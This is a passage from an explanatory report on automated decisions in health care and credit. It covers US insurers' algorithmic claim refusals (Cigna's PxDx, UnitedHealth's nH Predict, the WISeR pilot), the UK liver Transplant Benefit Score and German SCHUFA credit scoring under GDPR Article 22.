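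Harm from the funding level itself is harder to isolate. The person who started the petition has a partner with a brain tumour that affects balance and muscle strength. Under the old programme, the partner was on the third of four levels. After a reassessment, the algorithm assigned the third of eight, which the petition describes as "a fraction of the support", and the couple could not pay for the missing physiotherapy out of a pension of $900 a fortnight. The likely cause is the smaller budget rather than a fee for physiotherapy, because the government fully funds clinical care within a person's budget.

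Even this case does not prove that the algorithm made a mistake. An assessor may have recorded something wrongly, or the equations may give too little weight to the effects of a brain tumour. The government may also have set the new levels so that people with these needs receive less. Physiotherapy helped the partner to keep walking, so losing it threatens their health and independence whatever the explanation. Correcting the form would fix only a recording error. An override could make up for a poor weighting in an individual case, but if the government set the levels to provide less, it would have to change its policy or spend more.

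## Algorithms in US health insurance refusals

Australia's home care law openly binds officials to a computed result. American health insurers, by contrast, say that their software may approve a treatment but that only a doctor may refuse one as medically unnecessary. The dispute in the United States is over how much those doctors really decide.

Insurers can refuse to cover care at two points. Under prior authorisation, a doctor needs the insurer's approval before treating the patient, and a refusal often forces the patient to pay or go without. In claim review, the insurer examines the bill after the treatment, so a refusal costs somebody money but does not prevent the care.

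Prior authorisation is especially common in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed amount per member, so they usually gain when they spend less on care. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, these insurers received more than 46 million prior authorisation requests in 2022 and refused about 3.4 million (7.4%) in whole or in part.

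Insurers could not review that many requests without computers. Software can approve requests outright, choose which ones a person should review, show a nurse the relevant evidence, or predict how much care someone will need. Even a tool that can only approve requests may affect refusals, because it determines which cases reach a reviewer, who may also see the software's recommendation.

### PxDx and the bulk signature

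PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is a fixed rule that the insurer Cigna applies to bills for treatment that has already taken place. Staff drew up a list of tests and procedures, each matched with the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for it. The process runs as follows:

1. The patient's doctor sends a claim with one code for the diagnosis and another for the procedure.
2. Software checks whether the list contains that pair.
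3. If it does, Cigna can pay automatically.
4. If it does not, the software marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.
5. The medical director signs a batch of refusals electronically, and each patient gets a letter.

Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed refusals without opening the patient's file. One said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

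According to internal Cigna records that the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed, Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx case. In two months of 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims through the system, which would take about 100 hours in total at that rate. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, or roughly 40 hours' worth. If the records are right, the doctors' involvement was nominal, because nobody can read a medical file in a second.

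Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team behind PxDx, explained that an ordinary refusal passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay small bills without checking them. If a test costs $200 and an ordinary review costs $300, refusing the claim costs the company $100 more than paying it. A bulk signature costs almost nothing, so the same refusal now saves nearly $200. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. At that rate, the company loses very little money by refusing claims wrongly. If it refused 100 of these $200 claims, it would keep $19,000 of the $20,000 even if every appeal succeeded.

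In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff expected the company to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, although its staff had warned of "a negative customer experience".

Muney argues that the list screens out care that patients don't need or that could harm them, and that reviewing every refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. But two codes leave out most of what a doctor knows about a patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A blood test in autumn 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document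 one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. The company says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screening, and that these reviews do not deny anyone care because they come after treatment. This is true of the test in question, but a patient who has had to pay one such bill may hesitate to have another test.

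### How an average becomes a last day

The algorithm nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient should need after a hospital stay by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. A refusal at this stage can end treatment that the patient is already receiving. The algorithm came from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth managed care after hospital stays for the group's insurer, UnitedHealthcare, and for its rival Humana. The estimate is a statistical prediction, but UnitedHealth keeps the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a simple score or a learned model produces it.

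The Senate report describes a patient who on 3 June 2019 entered a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and rehabilitation. A naviHealth document projected 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

Invented numbers show what can go wrong even if the forecast is good. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25 and 31 days of care. The average is 16.6. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, a patient who needs T days gets

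covered days = min(T, 17).

Six of the ten go home when they are ready. The other four lose 1, 4, 8 and 14 days, a total of 27 of the 166 days the group needs. The errors only shorten stays, because nobody stays longer to use up the days that the first six did not need. The same forecast would be harmless if it were used for planning. The family could prepare for a return home around day 17, and a therapist could then check whether the patient could manage the stairs.

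The data may also reflect past refusals. A database of earlier stays records the care people received, which may be less than they needed if an insurer ended it early.

Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, reports that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. If managers applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgement. If they applied it to an average across patients, an employee could allow one long stay only by shortening others.

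UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that nH Predict did not make prior authorisation decisions about admission to facilities. An internal presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement, but the company said the presentation was in error if it suggested that the tool made these decisions. The company's reply does not address when coverage ends. Insurers generally say that only doctors issue final refusals on medical grounds, which could be true even if a company's staff treat the forecast as a deadline.

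### What the Senate investigation found

The subcommittee obtained refusal rates and more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers: UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused care after a hospital stay at about three times their overall refusal rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate. The refusal rate for this care rose most steeply at UnitedHealthcare.

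| Requests refused by UnitedHealthcare | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All care in post-hospital facilities | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Insurers only have to report their overall refusal rate, so regulators could not have seen the increase. It coincided with the arrival of naviHealth, which had its first full year of managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in 2022. But the timing is weak evidence that the algorithm was responsible. The refusal rate for post-hospital care had already begun to rise in 2020, before naviHealth took over. The government also relaxed some admission rules during the pandemic, which makes those years hard to compare.

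The most direct evidence about software comes from a different tool, an "auto authorization" model that UnitedHealthcare tested in early 2021. The model approved some requests and set the others aside for staff. According to minutes of a company committee, requests were handled faster and there was "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more refusals. The explanation given in the minutes was that the original reviewers had missed evidence against treatment. The subcommittee noted that clinicians still issued the refusals, but did so more often when they used the technology. It is unclear from the minutes whether the software helped clinicians spot unjustified requests or encouraged them to refuse justified ones, because nobody outside the company checked the patients' files.

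Other documents are more informative about motives. CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by refusing requests for inpatient care. It tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that the model approved too many cases that CVS thought should be refused. CVS later shelved a plan to require fewer authorisations because the plan would have reduced its savings too much. At UnitedHealthcare, a working group discussed using machine learning to flag refusals that patients were likely to appeal. The stated aim was to make the right decision earlier, but the subcommittee suspected that the company cared most about accuracy when patients would appeal.

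The subcommittee did not find that algorithms had caused the refusals. It called the pattern troubling whether it resulted from technology or human discretion, and it could not establish how much Humana used such tools to refuse care.

A high refusal rate does not necessarily mean that the refusals were wrong. The best estimate of wrongful refusals comes from the health department's inspector general, who examined a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from 2019 and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's rules, which would be 84,812 requests over the whole year. Requests for transfer to post-hospital facilities were among the most likely to be wrongly refused. The 13% figure covers all refusals, whether or not software played a part in them. Later reports by the inspector general on post-hospital care prompted two senators to demand more records from the three insurers, according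 to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, is the main case about nH Predict. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm, and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

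The complaint is also the source of the claim, often repeated online, that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". It alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their refusals and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong.

Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that Judge John Tunheim dismissed some of the claims in February 2025 and let others proceed. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about its use of AI in claims, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360 adds that these include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors'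 clinical judgement. The documents could show whether many of the allegations are true.

The case is moving slowly. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected patients. In August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, based on a doctrine that stops courts from second-guessing rates filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth said it had not understood the families' theory of damages earlier. The families replied in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year before. By February 2026, three of the eight plaintiffs were the estates of patients who had died, and in July *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution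 of Parties* (2026) asked to replace a fourth plaintiff, William Hull, with his executors.

Humana faces a similar class action over nH Predict. In the suit over PxDx, two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, allege that the company broke a California rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna calls the lawsuit "highly questionable". According to Potter, all three insurers were still defending these cases at the end of September 2026.

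### Rules that require a clinician's decision

California responded to such cases with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Under the law, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not base a decision solely on data about a group. Regulators may inspect the software.

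A coverage cut-off based only on the average stay of similar patients would break the rule on group data. Refusals that a doctor signs in bulk would be harder to challenge under the law, because it sets no minimum time for a review. A regulator would have to show that the doctor had not really made the decision. The law does not cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and federal law largely displaces state rules for Medicare Advantage, where UnitedHealthcare used nH Predict.

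Under federal rules that took effect in January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to check that a service is medically necessary. They may apply their own criteria only where traditional Medicare's are not fully established. To refuse post-hospital care in a particular setting, an insurer must determine that the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting.

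In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, issued a memo applying these rules to algorithms. An insurer may use software to predict how long someone will stay, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. In the example above, the patient who needs 25 days should therefore still have coverage on day 18. Humana's finance chief told investors that the company expected to approve more inpatient requests because of the new rules, which suggests that they have some effect. But the Senate subcommittee thought it was unclear whether refusals would fall. It recommended collecting refusal rates for each type of care, auditing insurers whose rates jump, and protecting human reviewers from pressure to approve a computer's recommendation without checking it.

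### WISeR: AI review in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval in advance. Since 1 January 2026, a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) has required it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for 41 types of service that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud and waste (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The most common of these services is a steroid injection into the spine for back pain. The pilot should run for six years.

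Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI, but the public knows little about how their systems work. A clinician must review every refusal. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, and lose the payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. CMS also cuts the pay of companies that score poorly on accuracy and speed. But low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to Cohen (2026) in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, which draws on records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS.

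Early figures from Texas suggest that the clinicians there do more than sign off on the software's decisions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that the contractor, Cohere Health, approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review. That means about 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first were approved later. Some of these may have been approved because the doctor's office sent missing documents, so the software was not necessarily wrong in all 22. Results elsewhere were harsher. According to EFF, two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved.

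The start was chaotic. CMS expected an answer within three days, but in February the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS learned that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. The Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, warned before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. CMS gave Innovaccer an extra month to open its online portal, but the portal still did not work by the new deadline of 5 February. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed launch.

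In the first study of the pilot, published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records in the six states with those elsewhere, from 2024 to June 2026. Patients in the pilot states had 15% fewer spinal steroid injections than the trend elsewhere would predict, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted treatments. Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that use of other services did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. The data include patients who are not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may be larger.

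The gap narrowed in the second three months. Contractors clearing a backlog could explain this, but doctors may also have learned what to put in a request. The study counts treatments, so it cannot distinguish care that was refused from care that was delayed or never requested. As Neprash says, it also cannot show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. A House committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred funding for WISeR, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government, including WISeR, expires on 11 December 2026.

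### Health, money and distress after a refusal

In a 2023 American Medical Association survey cited in the Senate report, 24% of doctors said prior authorisation had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, and 78% said patients sometimes abandoned treatment because of it. The survey covers all prior authorisation, whether or not an algorithm was used. It also counts doctors rather than patients, so a doctor who has seen one serious adverse event counts the same as a doctor who has seen ten.

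Other research suggests that less care is not always worse. The Senate report cites studies, including a 2018 comparison of hip fracture patients by Amit Kumar and colleagues, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-hospital care than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. Most of this research uses data from 2018 or earlier, before naviHealth managed care for UnitedHealthcare. Average results could also be good even if a minority of patients had to leave too soon, like the four in the example.

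The financial harm is easier to trace. PxDx mostly affects tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars, and former Cigna staff said that many patients simply pay. Van Terheyden's bill came from a documented wrongful refusal that began with software. Losing coverage for post-hospital care can cost far more. In 2022, the average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650. If the court accepts the Lokken family's account, their year of bills would be an example of this harm from an automated cut-off.

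None of this evidence compares patients whom an algorithm refused with patients whom a doctor refused after reading the file, so it cannot show whether automated refusals do more harm per case. But PxDx clearly increased the number of refusals, because Cigna would otherwise have paid many of the bills.

Reports on the WISeR pilot describe delays more than refusals. According to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days in April 2026, compared with one day for urgent cases and three for routine ones before the pilot. Almost 100 patients there were waiting for spinal injections. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients have called the pilot "horrendous", while federal officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

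In Ohio, one provider wrote on a feedback form that patients were phoning the office "crying in pain" while they waited for approval. Another reported watching three patients cry at the bedside because they had received no answer about a procedure for fractured vertebrae. These comments are first-hand accounts of distress, but they do not show how common it was, because people with complaints are more likely to fill in such a form. Some of the distress came from unfinished software and unanswered requests rather than from the AI's predictions.

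## The score that ranks patients for donor livers in Britain

The UK's transplant service can't choose to provide more livers the way American insurers could choose to pay for more treatment, and a liver given to one patient is unavailable to everyone else. At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the active waiting list, according to British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants* (2026). Since March 2018, software has ranked most such patients by the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), a statistical estimate of how much longer someone would live over the next five years with the liver on offer than without a transplant.

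No doctor compares the patients with each other, so the ranking is a fully automated decision. Doctors do decide who joins the list and whether to use a liver. Under the old system, most livers went first to the transplant centre for the donor's region, and the centre chose the patient.

### From donor to named patient

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the scheme, describes the procedure in *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). For a liver from an adult whose death doctors have confirmed by brain-stem tests, it runs as follows:

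1. Staff first offer the liver to priority groups, such as people who will die very soon without a transplant.
2. If none of them takes it, the software draws at random between two lists. There is a 90% chance that it picks the main list, of people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. There is a 10% chance that it picks people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time.
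3. On the main list, the software leaves out anyone whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. It scores the others and ranks them within blood groups.
4. NHSBT offers the liver to the patient at the top, whose transplant centre has 45 minutes to answer.
5. If the centre declines, the offer passes to the next named patient. After seven refusals because of the organ's condition, NHSBT offers it to all centres at once.

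The score is the difference between the areas under two survival curves:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt.

Here S₁(t) is the predicted probability that the patient will be alive t years after receiving this particular liver, and S₀(t) is the same probability without a transplant. Each area is the average number of years the patient would live out of the next five. For example, if S₁ falls in a straight line from 100% to 80%, the area is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 years.

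The policy lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. The patient facts include age, several blood test results, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen and, for cancer patients, the number and size of the tumours. The donor facts include age, cause of death and diabetes. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* (2025) explains that centres have to send regular updates because the ranking relies on the latest results they have sent.

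### What the five-year limit hides

Suppose a liver would suit both a man of 62 and a woman of 30. These numbers are invented:

| | Man, 62 | Woman, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived in the next five, with the liver | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years lived in the next five, without it | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Score** | **3.5 years** | **2.0 years** |
| Remaining lifetime with the liver | 15 years | 35 years |
| Remaining lifetime without it | 1 year | 3 years |
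| **Lifetime gain** | **14 years** | **32 years** |

The woman would gain more than twice as many years as the man, but he gets the offer because the score counts a quarter of his gain and only a sixteenth of hers.

A modelling study quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, applied the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) to 1,808 people assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit. Patients aged 60 and over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although their liver disease was equally severe on standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost identical, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Nearly all the difference came from predicted survival without one, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

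Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need, because its five-year limit makes nearly everyone's prospects after a transplant look alike. The developers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned that the limit would understate how much younger people stood to gain.

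There is still a case for offering the man the first liver, because both patients live if the woman can safely wait two years and another liver arrives within one. But she may not get a liver in time if new patients with higher scores keep joining the list. The score's fairness to younger people therefore depends a good deal on whether they eventually get a liver.

### Why a tumour lowered the score

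The TBS has one set of regression equations for people with liver cancer and another for everyone else, each based on a different group of past patients. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it, so adding a tumour to someone's record made a transplant look less urgent.

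The cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways, for instance because doctors put them on the waiting list for the tumour while their livers still worked fairly well. The average could then be correct for the group even though cancer does not protect patients. The fault was hard to spot because each set of equations could look reasonable on its own, but it showed up when researchers ran the same patient through both.

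During the scheme's first three years, apart from a suspension for Covid-19, the TBS rarely allocated livers to cancer patients. Yet charts in NHS Blood and Transplant's (NHSBT) *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* show that 80% of cancer patients listed in 2018/19 had a transplant within a year, up from 74% in 2014–17. Most of their livers probably came through routes where the transplant centre picks the patient. The share of cancer patients who had a transplant within a year fell to 55% in 2020/21, during the pandemic, and was 68% for those listed in 2023/24, after NHSBT had revised the equations.

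### Deaths, survival and access since 2018

Before the launch, researchers simulated allocating livers by need, by expected survival after the transplant and by the difference between the two (the benefit model). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most years of life.

The evidence compares patients before and after the change. Of the 2,808 adults listed for a non-emergency transplant in the three years to March 2017, 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. NHS Blood and Transplant puts the figure at 6% for 2018/19 and 8% for 2023/24. At the old rate, about 101 of the 927 people listed in 2023/24 would have died or become too ill, but 75 did. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly, so the fall in deaths on the list does not seem to have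 been offset by more deaths after surgery.

The improvement is smaller over two years. In that time, 12% of people listed in 2022/23 died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 13% of those listed in 2014–16. In the later group 68% received a liver, down from 74%, so a shortage of usable organs may have reduced the benefit.

The age groups fared very differently. These shares come from adding up the quarterly figures in the review's charts.

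| Age when listed | Transplant within a year, listed 2014–17 | Listed 2018/19 | Listed 2023/24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–39 | 63% | 65% | 49% |
| 40–49 | 69% | 59% | 54% |
| 50–59 | 67% | 73% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 69% | 83% | 72% |

The gap between the oldest and youngest groups in the table grew from 6 percentage points to 18 in the scheme's first year, before Covid-19. That makes the scheme a more likely cause than the pandemic, although the ranking became national at the same time. When transplants later became scarcer for everyone, people over 60 still did slightly better than before 2018, and younger adults did much worse. The difference persists. Among patients listed in 2022/23, 77% of the over-60s had a transplant within two years, compared with 62% of those aged 25 to 39.

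So far, the measurable harm to the youngest adults has been longer waits rather than more deaths. The share of 25- to 39-year-olds still on the list after a year rose from 27% to 42%, while the share who died or became too ill stayed at around 5%. Among people over 60, the share who died or became too ill fell from 14% to 9%. People aged 40–49 also waited longer, but the share of them who died or became too ill did not fall. It was 10% before and 11% after.

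The Edinburgh modelling suggests that many younger patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer, but only once their disease was at its most urgent, whereas some older patients could reach one before they were ill enough to qualify for the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, was quoted in the Financial Times as saying that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were, which seems a little too strong given these results.

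### More lives or fairer access

In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHSBT says it aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The record since 2018 supports the second aim, at least over the first year after listing. There is much less evidence for the first. The score counts only five years, so it cannot be used to tell whether the scheme has increased the total years people live. Saving a 62-year-old this year while a 30-year-old waits longer may raise or lower that total, depending on how the delay affects the younger patient.

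Delay can also cause harm that survival figures don't measure. One patient, who received a liver at 39, had waited more than three years without the strength to work, and told the groups behind the joint statement, "I wasn’t living; I was existing." Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned to die if life got any worse. The groups chose these accounts to support their case, and at least one came from someone on the variant syndrome list, which the TBS does not rank. Even so, the accounts are good evidence that a patient with a low risk of death can be in great need, and the score gives no weight to quality of life.

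Trivedi said that patients found the age gap especially unfair because younger people had often been born with liver disease, while older people more often had illnesses linked to drinking. Narayanan and colleagues observe that predictive scores favour whatever a formula can add up, and few committees would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for a history of drinking. They don't object to maximising benefit in itself, but they want the public to choose that principle openly.

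Predicting survival over a longer period would correct the calculation but wouldn't settle the ethical dispute. If the score counted whole lifetimes, the woman in the example would be credited with 32 years and the man with 14, and people in their sixties could be the ones who never reached the top. The score would also have to predict decades ahead using data from operations done decades ago. Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data or adjusting the formula so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. They are less keen on removing age from the inputs, though they think that would be easier to defend to the public. If older patients do die sooner than younger ones with the same level of liver disease, the scheme would save fewer lives without age than it does now.

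### Where doctors still decide

A transplant centre uses national criteria to decide whether to put a patient on the list. If a patient does not meet the criteria, the centre can appeal to a national panel. Approval allows the patient onto the list but does not raise their rank. The panel approved 118 of 139 adult cases between 2011 and 2020.

The surgeon makes the final decision on whether to accept a liver, and often declines. In the scheme's first 90 months, one patient received 34 named offers. But a centre that accepts may use the liver only for the patient named in the offer, even if the surgeon thinks someone else on the ward needs it more. As with Australia's home care algorithm, the clinician cannot replace the computed result. A surgeon who wants a liver out of turn for a super-urgent patient can negotiate with the surgeons whose patients rank higher. NHS Blood and Transplant mentions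 unspecified arrangements for exceptional cases but describes no such negotiation for patients ranked by the TBS.

Doctors have more freedom with livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped, because NHSBT offers these livers to a centre and lets it choose the patient. They accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in those 90 months. They are also about twice as likely to fail, so a doctor who wants to help a low-scoring patient may have only a riskier organ to offer. Named offers on the main list led to 2,389 transplants, or a little over a third, so the score determines who gets a liver less often than its critics sometimes imply.

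Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, learned by accident that the TBS existed. Her own liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, she was repeatedly told she would not understand. She worked out how age affected her score with a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of the researchers who reported the cancer fault. After her family had campaigned for four years, she received a liver that surgeons in Cambridge assigned to her directly, according to Big Brother Watch's *Computer says no* (2025).

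### Revisions up to 2026

NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) has changed the equations several times but kept the five-year limit. Statisticians updating the estimates got unexpected results, which they traced partly to the equations' baseline year of registration. The Liver Advisory Group, the committee responsible for the policy, agreed in spring 2021 to use 2013–2016 instead, according to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). The new estimates took effect on 4 October 2022. In May 2023 NHSBT removed the effect of being in hospital from the score of patients without cancer.

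A formal review then recommended a broader redesign. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often starts in early adulthood, describes the main proposals in *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to the draft. The new score would be based on need, including quality of life, and would no longer use unadjusted age. Patients with certain diagnoses would get extra points. Patients could calculate their own score and appeal against their priority, and the charity wants this to be possible immediately. It also complains that NHSBT has failed for more than five years to make changes it had already agreed to.

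The review has finished. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe, another of the researchers who reported the cancer fault, as one of two people leading the next phase. In November 2025, its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) said that work on the likely effects of the recommendations was under way, but gave no date for a new score. The allocation policy that took effect that October still ranks patients by the TBS, with age among the inputs. PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers donated after circulatory death until a new scheme has proved fair.

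## Automated credit scoring and the SCHUFA judgment

A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to miss payments, which matters mainly to the lender, whereas Britain's liver score estimates how much a patient stands to gain. Banks, phone companies and online shops use credit scores to answer applications within seconds. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv).

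SCHUFA does not lend money, and it has long maintained that its customers make the decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

### From an application to an instant refusal

Suppose a woman applies on a bank's website for a €1,000 loan to repair her car. The bank's software sends her details to a credit agency, which looks up her accounts, credit cards, loans and any unpaid debts. The agency's software compares her with past borrowers who had similar records. If 12% of them defaulted, it estimates her probability of default at 12% and sends the bank a score based on that figure. The bank's software compares the score with a cut-off and often checks her income too. It then rejects her application and displays the decision on her screen.

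The bank applies a fixed rule to a statistical score, and no employee looks at the application. The estimate may be accurate for the group even if she would have repaid the loan. Of 100 people with her record, 88 would repay, but the bank refuses all 100. People are not normally entitled to a loan, so refusing those 88 is not wrongful in the way that withholding a benefit is. The bank also never finds out which of the 100 would have repaid, so these errors are hard to detect.

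### What the lender's calculation leaves out

A lender that wants to maximise its profit should lend if

(1 − p) × profit > p × loss,

where the profit is what it earns from a repaid loan and the loss is what a default costs it. The two sides are equal when

p = profit / (profit + loss).

If the bank earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €900 on a default, it breaks even at a default risk of 100/1,000, or 10%. It therefore refuses the woman with the broken car, but would accept a man with an 8% risk who wants the same amount for a television.

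Suppose we could put a money value on the loan's effect on each of them. These figures are invented, and the cost of a default includes debt collection and worry.

| | Television, p = 8% | Car repair, p = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's expected result | +€20 | −€20 |
| **Decision** | **Loan** | **Refusal** |
| Applicant's gain if the loan is repaid | €100 | €1,500 |
| Applicant's loss from a default | €3,000 | €3,000 |
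| **Applicant's expected result** | **−€148** | **+€960** |

The woman needs the car to get to work, so she would gain far more from the loan than the bank would lose. The man would be better off without his loan. Neither fact affects the decision, because the lender's rule doesn't include the applicant's gain or loss. The rule also counts a loan as a success even if the borrower skipped meals to repay it.

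The rule protects borrowers to some extent, because defaults hurt them too. A bank that ignored p would also have to charge its reliable customers more. The German government similarly argues in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026), its answer to a parliamentary question, that sound credit checks also serve customers who pay reliably. But a more accurate p would not help the woman if her risk really is 12%. She would need the bank to find a cheaper way to bear the risk, or someone else to bear it.

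### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

An organisation may use such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

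Article 22 works as a ban, although it is worded as a right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in the SCHUFA case that an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected.

### When the score is the decision

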